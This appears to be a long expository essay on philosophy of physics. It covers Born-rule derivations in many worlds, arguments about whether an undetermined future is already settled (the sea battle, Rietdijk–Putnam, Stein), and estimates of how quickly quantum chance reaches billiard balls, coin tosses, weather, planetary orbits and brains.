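Supporters of many worlds have hoped to derive the Born rule from the rest of quantum theory. Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, checks five well-known derivations for one assumption, *additivity*. Additivity means that if two results exclude each other, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their separate probabilities. For example, the chance of rolling a one or a two with a fair die is one sixth plus one sixth.

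Zhang proves that additivity, though it seems obvious, doesn't follow from the other assumptions physicists commonly make. Two of these are that something certain has probability 1, and that the probability of a result doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures with it. A rule that gives each of two results a probability of one quarter, and "one or the other" a probability of 1, satisfies both but breaks additivity.

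| Derivation | Starting point | Role of additivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gleason, 1957 | Probabilities for every complete set of results | Assumed openly |
| Busch, 2003 | The same, for a wider class of measurements | Assumed openly, in a stronger form |
| Deutsch, 1999 | Rational betting | Hidden in a rule about prizes |
| Zurek, 2005 | A symmetry of entangled states | A weak form, which leaves a gap |
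| Finkelstein, 1963, and Hartle, 1967 | Frequencies in an infinite series of measurements | Missing, which leads to a contradiction |

Three of the five derivations assume additivity, and the other two have problems because they lack some or all of it. Wojciech Zurek assumes only that a result either occurs or doesn't, and that these two probabilities add up to 1. Zhang shows that this is enough when the probabilities are fractions such as 9/25, but not when they are irrational numbers. James Hartle's method gives two conflicting answers for a mixture of quantum states, and assuming additivity removes the conflict.

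Deutsch's argument gets additivity from an assumption about prizes, that if every prize rises by £10, the game becomes worth £10 more. That holds only if the shares Ana gives to the results add up to 1. Zhang also finds that the argument depends heavily on the extra device. For a system with two results on its own, fourth powers would satisfy all of Deutsch's assumptions as well as squares do. Equal weights would still give even odds, but weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would give about 24 to 76 instead of 36 to 64. Excluding such rules requires extra systems with unlimited numbers of states.

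Zhang concludes that these derivations produce probability only if they assume something like it. Zhang analyzes Deutsch's original version and leaves Wallace's later proof for future work. If the conclusion also holds there, many worlds would no longer have a derivation of the Born rule from a deterministic equation alone. That would put it level with its rivals, since collapse theories build the rule into their laws and pilot-wave theory needs quantum equilibrium.

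### Laws that allow only one history

In ordinary many worlds, the Schrödinger equation determines everything that follows from a given starting state, but it allows any number of starting states, each of which would lead to a different collection of branches. The philosopher Eddy Chen has proposed a version in which the laws also fix the starting state, so the theory satisfies what Penrose called strong determinism.

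To explain why eggs break but never reassemble, physicists already need an assumption about how the universe began, usually that it started in an extremely orderly state. A vast number of quantum states would be orderly enough. Chen proposes a law that the universe began in the even mixture of all of them. A given set of states has only one even mixture, so this law allows only one starting state. Chen treats the mixture as the real state of the universe, not as a summary of our ignorance, and it changes according to a version of the Schrödinger equation for mixtures. Without collapse or hidden variables, nothing else can vary, so the laws allow exactly one history of the universe as a whole.

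The same law wouldn't have this effect in the rival theories. In pilot-wave theory, the particles could still have started in different places, and in a collapse theory, the result would still be a matter of chance. Even in many worlds, the proposal works only if the law specifies exactly which states count as orderly, and physicists don't yet know enough about the early universe to write such a law.

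For Ana, it would mean that the laws determined, without reference to the state of the world at breakfast, that one Ana would leave and another would stay. It would still make sense to say that the laboratory could have prepared her atom differently, but under these laws that could happen only in another branch.

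## Whether an undetermined future could already be settled

If a collapse theory is true, nothing in the state of the world at breakfast determines which way Ana's atom will go. There could still be a fact about this at breakfast, as there is on Sudbery's picture of a single real history. Two arguments conclude that there must be such a fact. One goes back to Aristotle and uses only logic, and the other dates from the 1960s and uses relativity. Some of their supporters go further and conclude that the past forces the future or that nobody can prevent it, but neither argument shows that.

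### The sea battle

Aristotle asked whether a statement such as "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. Medieval logicians turned his puzzle into a careful argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives a version that follows Richard of Lavenham, who wrote around 1380. It runs roughly like this:

1. Either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there won't.
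2. If there will be one, it was true yesterday that there would be one two days later.
3. Nobody can now change what was true yesterday.
4. So if there will be a battle, nobody can now change the fact that one was coming.
5. If nobody can change that fact, nobody can now prevent the battle.
6. By the same reasoning, if there won't be a battle, nobody can now start one.
7. So whichever of the two happens tomorrow, nobody can now make it otherwise.

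The argument doesn't mention laws of nature, so it would apply just as well in a world full of chance. If we replace the battle with Ana's atom going up, the conclusion is that nobody, not even the technician at the magnet, can now affect where the atom goes.

A shorter version of the argument is mistaken. It claims that if "The atom will go up" is true, the atom must go up, so it has no alternative. But "must" here means only that the prediction can't be true if the atom goes down. Similarly, a widow must have been married, but it doesn't follow that her marriage was inevitable. Lavenham's version avoids this mistake because step 3 gives a separate reason to think the outcome is beyond anyone's control.

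### True but not inevitable

Lavenham believed that God already knows what people will freely choose, so he accepted that statements about tomorrow are true or false today. He rejected step 3, as William of Ockham had done earlier in the century.

Ockham argued that some statements are about the past only in their grammar. For example, "Ana ate her last breakfast at home yesterday" is true only if she never eats breakfast there again, which depends on what she does today. Likewise, "It was true yesterday that the atom would go up" depends on whether the atom goes up. Philosophers now call such truths *soft facts*, and they call truths that don't depend on anything later *hard facts*. Nobody can change a hard fact about yesterday, but a soft fact can still depend on what people do now.

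Critics reply that some hard fact about yesterday must have made the prediction true. Grandjean describes an answer by Fabrice Correia and Sven Rosenkranz, who agree that every truth needs something in reality to make it true but see no reason why it has to lie in the present or the past. On their view, tomorrow's battle can make today's prediction true. That works only if tomorrow's battle is part of reality, so Ockham's reply fits naturally with a settled future.

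The reply also needs one of the possible futures to be the one that will actually happen. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green called this future the "thin red line", and they thought it caused trouble for what people say afterwards. Suppose the line at breakfast leads to the atom going up. On the possible evening when it went down instead, Ana would say, "So it was going to go down." On a simple version of the theory she would be wrong, because the line from breakfast led to "up". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a repair, which lets the line depend on the moment from which someone is judging. Judged from an evening on which the atom has gone down, the line from breakfast leads to "down".

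Other critics, including the logician Richmond Thomason, think that singling out one future contradicts indeterminism. This objection is weaker if indeterminism is a claim about what the laws allow, since the real history can then be one of several that the laws permit, as with Sudbery's die.

### Neither true nor false

Thomason proposed that a statement is true at a moment if it is true in every future still possible at that moment, false if it is false in every one, and otherwise neither. At breakfast, there are possible futures in which the atom goes up and others in which it goes down, so "The atom will go up" is neither true nor false. On this view, there was also no truth yesterday about which way the atom would go for Lavenham's argument to carry forward.

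On this rule, "The atom will go up or it will go down" is true because it holds in every possible future, even though neither of its parts is true. An earlier proposal by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had a worse problem. He added a third value, "undetermined", and calculated the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts, so "It will go up or it won't" also comes out undetermined. The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior pointed out that changing the rules would not help. Any such method must give "it will or it won't" the same value as "it will or it will", since each joins two undetermined parts, but only the first is obviously true.

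Thomason's rule also fits badly with how people judge predictions. If Ana says at breakfast that the atom will go up, and it does, her friends will say in the evening that she was right. But on Thomason's rule, her statement wasn't true when she made it. John MacFarlane's solution is to let a statement's truth depend on when it is assessed as well as when it is made. Ana's prediction is then true as assessed in the evening, but not as assessed at breakfast.

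### All such predictions are false

Todd (2021), in a book also called *The Open Future*, argues that "will" means "in every future that is still possible". So at breakfast, "The atom will go up" and "The atom will go down" are both false. Prior had favoured a similar view.

Todd argues that this doesn't breach elementary logic, because the two statements aren't opposites. The opposite of "It will go up" is "It is not the case that it will go up", which is true. He thinks people miss the difference because of a habit of speech. Someone who says "I don't think he is honest" usually means "I think he isn't honest", although the words could also mean that the speaker has no opinion. In the same way, people hear "It's not the case that it will" as "It will not".

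Todd accepts that if the atom might go down, we should have zero confidence in "The atom will go up", even though an even bet on it would be fair. He therefore has to explain betting as something other than betting that a prediction is true. He also denies that, once the atom has gone up, it must have been true at breakfast that it would. Most people would find that principle harder to give up than the idea of an open future.

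He assumes that the laws leave several futures possible and that future things don't exist. His book therefore explains how to reason if the future is unsettled. It doesn't give someone who believes that future events are real any reason to think the future is unsettled.

The replies differ as follows, if the atom does in fact go up:

| Reply | "The atom will go up", said at breakfast | "It will go up or it will go down" | The breakfast prediction, judged in the evening |
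|---|---|---|---|
| Ockham | True, but not inevitable | True | True |
| Thomason | Neither true nor false | True | Not true when Ana made it |
| MacFarlane | Neither, if judged at breakfast | True | True |
| Todd | False | False | False |

The sea-battle argument fails to prove that the future is settled, because step 1 has two readings. It could mean that there is already a fact about which of the two will happen. But that is what it means for the future to be settled, so the argument would assume its conclusion. Or it could mean, as Thomason reads it, only that every possible future contains one or the other, which someone who thinks the future is unsettled can accept. The later steps are meant to get from "settled" to "unpreventable", and Ockham's distinction blocks them.

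Butterfield warns against inferring a theory of time from a theory of language. Someone who thinks that past, present and future are equally real could still have good reasons to use a logic with three truth values or branching futures. So we can't tell from logic whether the future is settled, and people who want to argue that it is have mostly turned to physics.

### What time is it on Andromeda?

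In special relativity, people in relative motion disagree about what is happening now far away. At walking speed, the size of the disagreement is the time light takes to cross the distance, multiplied by the walker's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and 1.5 metres per second is one two-hundred-millionth of the speed of light. Dividing 2.5 million years by 200 million gives 0.0125 years, or about four and a half days. Closer to home the effect is tiny:

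| Place | Distance | Shift in "now" for someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 light-seconds | 6 billionths of a second |
| The nearest star | 4.2 light-years | Two thirds of a second |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million light-years | About four and a half days |

Roger Penrose made the example famous, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it with two people who pass each other on foot. In a slightly simpler version, Ana walks towards Andromeda past a neighbour sitting on a bench. If we ignore the galaxies' relative motion, Ana's "now" on Andromeda is four and a half days later than the neighbour's. If an Andromedan fleet sets off to attack the Earth two days after the neighbour's "now", it has already left according to Ana but not according to him. Neither of them can know about the launch, because its light will take 2.5 million years to arrive.

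### From two walkers to a settled future

The Dutch physicist Cornelis Rietdijk published an argument based on this disagreement in 1966. Putnam (1967), in *Time and Physical Geometry*, independently made much the same argument. He began with what he took to be the ordinary view, that everything that exists now is real and nothing else is. He added that no observer is privileged, meaning that if you are real for me, whatever is real for you is real for me.

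The argument can apply to Ana's own future, with Andromeda as an intermediate step. Suppose the atom will fly eight hours after breakfast and will in fact go up.

- While Ana sits at breakfast, an Andromedan is, by her "now", shuffling towards the Earth at 11 centimetres per second. The Andromedan is therefore real for her.
- The Andromedan's "now" on Earth is eight hours later than Ana's breakfast. The atom's going up is therefore real for the Andromedan.
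- Since there are no privileged observers, the atom's going up is real for Ana at breakfast.

Other speeds and distances give the same result for any event, however far in the future or the past. So the ordinary view contradicts itself in a relativistic world, because it implies that the atom's going up is real at breakfast and also that it isn't, since it hasn't happened yet. Putnam concluded that all events are real, that people live in a four-dimensional world, the *block universe*, and that "Aristotle was wrong" to deny truth values to statements about tomorrow. He thought the problem had been "solved by physics and not by philosophy".

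Some critics dispute that relativity gives anyone a real "now" at a distance. Physicists can time a light signal to Andromeda and back, but to say when it arrived they have to assume something about how fast it travelled each way. Einstein assumed that the two speeds are equal. If that is only a convention, the four and a half days come from a choice about how to label events, and Ben-Yami argues in *Causal Order, Temporal Order, and Becoming in Special Relativity* that Rietdijk and Putnam's argument is then unsound. But the philosopher David Malament proved in 1977 that Einstein's definition of simultaneity is the only one in the theory's geometry that meets some very weak conditions. That makes it a natural choice, though it doesn't show that reality depends on it.

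### Stein's reply

The philosopher Howard Stein rejected the argument in 1968 and returned to it in Stein (1991), *On Relativity Theory and Openness of the Future*. He asked which events could count as already definite for someone at a particular place and time, if the answer had to use only the geometry of relativity. He set four conditions:

- "Definite" is relative to a here and now, meaning one point in space and time.
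- If one event is definite as of a second, then whatever is definite as of the first is definite as of the second.
- Every event is definite as of itself.
- For every here and now, something is still unsettled.

He also assumed that every event that could have influenced the here and now is definite. These events make up its *past light cone*, and a signal from any of them could have arrived without travelling faster than light.

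Stein then proved that nothing else can be definite. Suppose some event on Andromeda, too distant for any signal to have passed between it and Ana, were definite for her at breakfast. Such events are all geometrically equivalent, so all of them would be definite for her, and the same would hold for anyone anywhere. But two steps of this kind lead from any event to any other, as the trip through Andromeda and back to the laboratory showed. By the second condition, everything would then be definite for Ana, including her whole future, which contradicts the fourth condition.

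On Stein's definition, the Sun as it was nine minutes ago is definite for Ana, but the Sun as it was seven minutes ago isn't, because sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach her. Nothing that has happened on Andromeda in the last 2.5 million years is definite for her yet. Whether she is walking makes no difference, because as she passes the bench, she and her neighbour are at the same point and have the same past light cone. They therefore agree about what is definite, so the puzzle about the fleet no longer arises.

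Putnam had considered this solution and objected that it gave one person a special status. That objection fails because the same rule gives every point in space and time its own light cone. His other objection is stronger. If a man called Oscar lives his whole life too far away for any signal from him to have reached Ana yet, it will later be true for her that Oscar existed, although it was never true for her that he exists now. Anyone who accepts Stein's definition has to accept this consequence. Stein would answer that relativity gave up the notion of what exists "now" at a distance, and that Rietdijk and Putnam begged the question by relying on it.

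Czerniawski (2020), in a paper also called *Time and Physical Geometry*, thinks Stein misread Putnam. Stein treats "real" as a relation between two events, and Putnam's argument works better if an event is simply real or not. Czerniawski still finds a weak point in the proof, which relies on a stronger interpretation than necessary.

Stein's theorem shows that relativity is compatible with an unsettled future, but it can't show that the future is unsettled, since his fourth condition assumes that something is unsettled. *The Rietdijk–Putnam–Maxwell Argument*, a survey of eleven objections and the answers to them, similarly concludes that the mathematics of special relativity doesn't decide whether the argument is valid. One can add a universal present to the theory, as the standard version of pilot-wave theory does. In some highly symmetrical solutions of general relativity, the universe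 also divides naturally into successive moments.

### Real, but not forced by the past

Rietdijk thought he had proved determinism. He reasoned that if the atom has already gone up for somebody who is real for Ana, then the result was fixed long ago and she has no free will. His reasoning is mistaken even if the block universe is correct.

Even if the atom goes up in the real block universe, the laws may allow another block universe with the same past in which it goes down. If so, the laws are indeterministic, and the atom goes up by chance in the real one. Similarly, a complete list of last year's lottery numbers contains every result, but the list did not make the balls fall as they did.

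The Dutch philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks uses "block determinism" for the idea that there is one complete history, and "physical determinism" for determinism in the usual sense. Block determinism amounts to little more than the fact that what will happen will happen. Either kind of determinism can hold without the other. For example, if the universe grows as time passes and future events don't exist yet, the future could be unsettled even though deterministic laws allow only one.

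The word "already" is misleading, because calling tomorrow's result "already real" suggests that it existed this morning. In the block universe the result exists tomorrow, in the way that Rome exists in Italy. Savitt (2021), in *Notes to Being and Becoming in Modern Physics*, adds that arguments like Rietdijk's are closer to fatalism than to determinism, because they use neither causes nor laws. He uses "fatalism" to mean only that the future is somehow fixed and out of our control. These arguments don't support the kind of fatalism on which Oedipus would have met his fate whatever he did.

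The Internet Encyclopedia makes a related mistake when it calls the launch of the Andromedan fleet "unavoidable". Ana can't prevent the launch, but only because nothing she does can reach Andromeda in time, and that would be equally true if the future were unsettled. The geometry gives no reason to think that the Andromedans themselves couldn't have called it off. If they had, the block would have contained a fleet that stayed at home.

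### Collapse without a universal present

A block universe can therefore contain chance, but collapse theories have a problem with relativity. In GRW, a collapse changes the quantum state everywhere at the same time, but relativity doesn't define a single "same time" for the whole universe.

Muciño Gómez discusses the problem using an entangled pair of atoms. Alice and Bob are far apart and each measures the vertical spin of one atom, so their results must be opposite. One way of dividing space and time into moments puts Bob's measurement after Alice's, so just before she measures, her chance of getting "up" is one half. An equally good division puts Bob's measurement first. If he got "down", the state has already collapsed and Alice is certain to get "up". Just before she measures it, her atom's spin therefore seems to be both definite and indefinite at the same place and time.

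Muciño Gómez, following earlier work on relativistic collapse, answers that an entangled atom's spin belongs to the quantum state of a whole slice through space and time, not to the place where the atom is. Two different slices pass through Alice's laboratory, and they have different states. On this view, the atom's spin can differ between the two slices without contradiction.

Whether a result is undetermined therefore depends on the slice. Alice's result is a matter of chance given one slice but certain given another that includes Bob's result. The theory is still indeterministic, because slices before both measurements leave both results open.

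Some collapse theories describe matter as a density spread through space. In a relativistic version, one can calculate the density at each point from the quantum state on that point's past light cone. Bob's measurement lies outside Alice's light cone, so it doesn't affect the matter in her laboratory, and he can't use it to send her a signal. The light-cone rule fits well with Stein's definition, because the matter at a point depends only on events that are definite there. Other collapse theories describe matter as a pattern of "flashes" at the centres of the collapses. Physicists have published relativistic models of both kinds.

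Some critics also object that such a world has no single story, because someone who knew every state along one set of slices might be unable to work out the states along another. Muciño Gómez replies that this person could work them out if they also knew the law that governs the state between collapses, which a historian of the universe would surely want to know anyway.

### Futures that branch from a point

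Logicians often draw an indeterministic world as a tree, with one trunk for the past and many branches for the possible futures. Saul Kripke suggested this in a letter to Prior in September 1958. In the simplest version, each fork is a moment of the whole universe, so everything everywhere splits at once when Ana's atom reaches the magnet, which again requires a universal "now".

In 1992 Belnap replaced the moments with events at single points, in a theory called *branching space-times*. A possible history is a collection of events in which any two could both have influenced some later event. The atom going up and the atom going down could never both influence the same later event, so they belong to different histories. Two histories can separate only at particular points, such as the one where chance settles the atom's path, and they share everything outside the future light cones of those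 points. The difference between Ana's two futures therefore spreads no faster than light. On Andromeda, the history in which she leaves and the one in which she stays are the same for the next 2.5 million years.

The model can also represent Bell's correlations accurately, though it doesn't explain them. If Alice and Bob each measure an unentangled atom, there are two possible results on each side and four possible histories. If the atoms are entangled and the magnets point the same way, only two of those histories exist, the ones in which one result is "up" and the other is "down". Nothing that happens at either magnet alone explains why the other two are missing. Belnap and his colleagues Thomas Müller and Kohei Kishida call such cases "funny business".

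Most people who use branching space-times think that only one of the possible histories will come about, whereas in Everett's many-worlds interpretation every branch is real. The model leaves open whether there is already a fact about which history will come about. Belnap thought there wasn't, but someone who agrees with Ockham that there is can add a "thin red line" marking one history as the actual future.

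The histories can also be drawn as separate lines that match for a while and then differ, with no shared trunk. The definition of determinism in terms of matching worlds uses this picture, as does the idea that Everett's worlds run side by side. MacFarlane objects that parallel lines leave out real indeterminism, because each person is on one line from the start and the others were never possibilities for her. Defenders of the parallel picture reply that the laws allowed all of the lines and that any of them could have been the real one.

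## How far quantum chance reaches into everyday events and decisions

Ana's laboratory amplifies a difference in one atom's path into a moving pointer, a telephone call and perhaps a new life abroad. Few other things in her day depend on such a device, but quantum chance, if it is real, could still affect them. Collisions and air currents also magnify small differences, as chaotic systems do, and nerve cells may too. Their importance here depends on how long each takes to magnify a quantum-sized difference to everyday size.

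### Eight collisions

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, work this out for billiard balls. The more sharply a ball's wavefunction fixes its position, the less sharply it fixes its sideways speed, and sideways speed turns into a change of position as the ball rolls. The smallest possible uncertainty about where one ball will strike another is

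2√(ħ*l*/*mv*)

where *l* is the distance between collisions, *m* the ball's mass and *v* its speed. For a ball of 160 grams that rolls one metre at one metre per second, this is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, about a thirtieth of the width of a proton.

A ball that hits another slightly off the expected point leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error in its position grows until the next collision. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2*l*/*r*, where *l* is the distance the ball travels between collisions and *r* is its radius. For a ball with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that travels 1 metre between collisions, the factor is about 70.

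| Collisions | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ m |
| 4 | A millionth of a millimetre |
| 6 | 6 thousandths of a millimetre |
| 7 | 0.4 mm |
| 8 | 2.9 cm, the ball's radius |

After eight collisions, quantum theory no longer fixes which ball a billiard ball will hit next. If the balls are half a metre apart, the same formula gives nearly ten collisions. The estimate leaves out friction, which would stop many real balls before then.

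Vibrations and draughts would spoil a player's forecast of the ball's path much sooner than quantum uncertainty would. But they are part of the state of the world, so only quantum uncertainty could make the path undetermined.

The calculation uses only the wavefunction and the geometry of the balls, so its result is the same in every interpretation but means something different in each. In a collapse theory, the ball takes one path by chance. In pilot-wave theory, the collisions magnify undetectable differences in exact position, and the path was determined all along. In many worlds, the ball takes all the paths, in different branches.

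When objects collide repeatedly, quantum uncertainty in their positions grows until quantum theory no longer fixes which ones will collide next. This takes 25 collisions for heavy bumper cars but less than one for air molecules. Between collisions, a nitrogen molecule's position becomes uncertain by nearly twenty times its own radius, so within about a billionth of a second quantum theory doesn't fix which molecule it will hit.

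### Coin tosses

Albrecht and Phillips argue that if Ana had tossed a coin instead of ringing the laboratory, that too would have been a quantum measurement. The nerve signals that trigger a toss vary in timing by about a thousandth of a second. One explanation is that the number of open ion channels, the tiny pores that let charged atoms into a nerve cell, varies at random. Jostling water molecules open and close these channels. According to the billiard formula, quantum uncertainty dominates a water molecule's path in less than one collision, though the uncertainty is smaller than in air.

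Albrecht and Phillips assume a coin one centimetre across that spins about 640 times a second. Timing errors at the launch and the catch together change its flight time by about 0.7 milliseconds. At that spin rate, this is nearly half a turn, enough to make the result a matter of quantum chance.

They call this a "plausibility argument", and its weak point is the spin rate. People usually spin a coin 35 to 40 times a second. At that rate, the same timing error turns the coin by only about ten degrees, which would change the result in perhaps one toss in ten. Other variations could still make the argument work. An ordinary toss has about twenty turns, so a 2 or 3 per cent change in the spin rate is enough to reverse the result. But someone would have to show that quantum noise in nerves and muscles produces changes of that size.

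The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports his finding that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way. The coin's flight therefore adds hardly any chance, so any quantum chance must come from the person who tosses it.

The fifty-fifty odds of a coin toss don't need a quantum explanation either. In *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, Mahadevan and Yong describe how Joseph Keller plotted launch speed against spin in 1986 and marked which launches give heads and which give tails. The two results form alternating stripes that get narrower as the toss becomes more vigorous, so any ordinary spread of vigorous launches covers about equal areas of heads and tails. An unsteady thumb would therefore produce fifty-fifty odds even if its every movement were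 determined.

Keller's coin spins end over end, but real coins also wobble. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery calculated in 2007 that the wobble makes coins land on the side they started from about 51 per cent of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues tested this with 48 people and 350,757 tosses in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023). The coins landed on the starting side 50.8 per cent of the time, ranging from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent for individual people, and on heads 50.0 per cent of the time. Someone who sees which side a coin starts on can therefore predict the result slightly better than chance, but nobody has done this with a silver atom.

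Albrecht and Phillips make the much broader claim that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. They invite counterexamples, and the physicist Sean Carroll suggested betting on the millionth digit of π, which is the same in every possible world. Albrecht and Phillips reply that such a bet is fair only because people choose which digit to bet on without regard to its value, and that this choice involves noisy neurons. This seems strained, since someone who picks the millionth digit because a million is a round number can still reasonably bet at odds of one in ten, and not knowing the digit is enough to explain why.

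### Weather

Turbulent air contains swirls of all sizes, and a disturbance in small swirls spreads to larger ones. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, ask whether the random jostling of air molecules is enough to start this process. Full simulations can't handle turbulence as strong as the atmosphere's, so they used a simplified model that keeps one number for each size of swirl. They found that the time the randomness takes to reach swirls of size *ℓ* is

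3.4 *ε*^(−1/3) *ℓ*^(2/3)

where *ε* is the rate at which the turbulence loses energy. For typical air near the ground, this gives:

| Size of swirl | Time until it is random |
|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 2 seconds |
| 1 metre | 10 seconds |
| 100 metres | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 kilometre | 17 minutes |

The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula. In an ordinary chaotic system, reducing the initial error lengthens the forecast, but here it makes almost no difference once the error is small enough. Bandak and colleagues estimate that noise vastly weaker than molecular noise would have the same effect. So it hardly matters whether the jostling of molecules is wholly quantum, as Albrecht and Phillips think, or only partly so. Bandak and colleagues stress that nobody has yet confirmed the result for the full equations of fluid motion.

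Small disturbances take longer to change larger weather systems. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in physics-based weather models, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and reducing them further helps less and less. The limit on forecasts is usually estimated at about two weeks, and modern models put it modestly higher. If chance at the scale of molecules is real, whether it will rain on Ana's street a month from now is probably still undetermined.

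A long forecast from an AI weather model isn't good evidence that the real atmosphere is determined for a month. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports useful forecasts of past weather out to at least 33 days, after machine learning had adjusted their starting conditions. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors, because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions.

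### Three bodies and the planets

Gravity is a much slower amplifier. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other. They ran each of 1,212 cases until one body escaped, then reversed all the velocities and checked whether the bodies returned to where they had started. Newton's laws say they should, but rounding errors grow along the way. The fraction of cases that failed was about

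1.4 × *ε*^0.029

where *ε* here is the error the computer tolerates. An error of 10⁻¹⁵ gives about half, and an error of 10⁻⁵¹ still gives 5 per cent.

The second figure applies to black holes of a million solar masses placed about a parsec (3.3 light-years) apart, because a parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths. The Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to fail. A follow-up paper, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (Boekholt and Portegies Zwart, 2023), found that the share rises to about 30 per cent when the bodies start with more sideways motion, and to about 50 per cent for trios as small as dust grains. By its formulas, a difference of one Planck length takes at least about two million years to grow to the size of the black holes' orbits.

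Both papers describe these systems as fundamentally unpredictable, but an unpredictable system can still be determined. The systems' future would be undetermined only if positions had no exact values below the Planck length or were disturbed by chance, and no tested theory covers that scale. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) also found stable and chaotic starting points mixed together even when neighbouring points differed by a 320th of a Planck length. In the stable regions, a disturbance of that size makes no large difference.

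The solar system is also chaotic, but small errors in the planets' positions take about 5 million years to grow by a factor of 2.7. At that rate, an error of one Planck length would take about 500 million years to grow to the Earth's distance from the sun, so eclipses a century from now are effectively determined.

### Brains

A brain might amplify quantum chance as air does, or average it away. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a robot designed to damp out microscopic noise. Averaging can do this. If a decision depends on the average activity of 10,000 neurons with independent noise, the noise in that average is a hundred times smaller than in one neuron. Such a brain would make the same choice nearly every time when the reasons strongly favour one option. Noise could change the choice only when the options are nearly balanced, as they are for Ana.

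Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, think quantum chance is damped out in planets but not in brains, because nervous systems are chaotic. They point out that quantum events affect the body all the time, for example when a photon changes a molecule of rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment in the eye. A single photon can be enough to make a rod cell in the retina respond.

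The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a neuron would decohere within 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take at least about a thousandth of a second to act. This is a strong objection to the idea that the brain is a quantum computer, but it doesn't show that brains are free of quantum chance. Ana's detector also decoheres almost instantly, yet its result is still undetermined if a collapse theory is true.

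Potter and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the future is therefore open in the sense of undetermined. Bell's theorem rules out only local hidden variables that satisfy measurement independence, though they say it seems to rule out hidden variables in general. Pilot-wave theory remains possible, and if it is true, quantum noise is determined even when it is amplified.

Chance is most likely to enter the brain through ion channels, which help determine whether and for how long a neuron fires. Neuroscientists routinely describe their opening and closing with probabilities. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has said that nobody knows how much of this randomness comes from magnified quantum fluctuations and how much from ordinary molecular motion. Albrecht and Phillips would answer that ordinary molecular motion in water is itself quantum. Even if they are right, the noise may not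 change decisions. Haim Sompolinsky, another neuroscientist, doubts that quantum fluctuations have a role in thinking, but agrees nobody can rule out that the brain's choices are sometimes undetermined.

### Aaronson's freebits

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks quantum chance that obeys the Born rule would make a person no freer than a radioactive atom. His *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) explores whether people could be unpredictable in a stronger way, so that nobody could even work out the odds of what they will do. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Weather probably doesn't have it, since forecasters' probabilities are reliable.

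His proposal depends on the *no-cloning theorem*, which says that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine could turn an "up" atom into two "up" atoms and a "down" atom into two "down" atoms. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, it would turn Ana's atom into

0.707 (up, up) + 0.707 (down, down)

which is an entangled pair. Two true copies of her atom would also include "up, down" and "down, up". A predictor who wanted to copy Ana's brain might therefore miss exactly the details that matter.

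Aaronson imagines that some quantum states, which he calls *freebits*, have survived since the Big Bang without leaving a trace in anything large enough to measure without disturbing it. Light from a laser doesn't qualify, because a predictor could examine the laser and work out the odds for its light. The best candidate is the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has travelled through space since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But the hot gas that emitted it may count as something a predictor could have measured. It would also be odd if people lost this kind of freedom in a deep mine because the radiation couldn't reach them.

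The brain would also have to magnify a freebit quickly enough to change a decision. The freebit couldn't have other visible effects, or a predictor could learn about it from those. Aaronson doesn't know whether the magnification would take seconds, hours or days, but thinks neuroscience could find out.

Freebits would not make the future less determined. Under deterministic laws, the universe's first state would fix the freebits and everything that follows from them, but nobody could find out what they are. Aaronson adds an idea from the philosopher Carl Hoefer. Because the basic laws work in both directions of time, one could say that Ana's choice explains the early state of a freebit, rather than the reverse. Aaronson allows this kind of explanation only for microscopic facts that have no other effects, which prevents paradoxes.

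Aaronson's freebit proposal needs several things to be true at once, and there is no direct evidence that freebits exist. Aaronson himself remains sceptical. The proposal's merit is that experiments could refute it, for instance by showing that a brain is as predictable as a computer with a random-number generator.

### From the next second to the next century

The share of events that quantum chance could change has no single value, because it depends on how finely one describes them. In the next second, the cups and chairs in Ana's kitchen will almost certainly stay where they are, but almost none of the collisions between air molecules around them is determined if chance is real. As time passes, the differences reach larger things:

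| Time ahead | What quantum chance could have changed | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A billionth of a second | Which molecule an air molecule hits | Simple formula |
| 8 seconds | The path of a billiard ball | The same formula, without friction |
| 17 minutes | Swirls of air a kilometre across | Simplified model of turbulence |
| A few weeks | Which days are stormy | Error growth in weather models |
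| 2 million years | The orbits of some trios of black holes | Simulations, and an assumption about the Planck length |
| 500 million years | Where the planets are in their orbits | Rough extrapolation |

A detector like Ana's can bring quantum chance directly into everyday events, as can a cosmic ray that alters a strand of DNA or a bit in a computer's memory.

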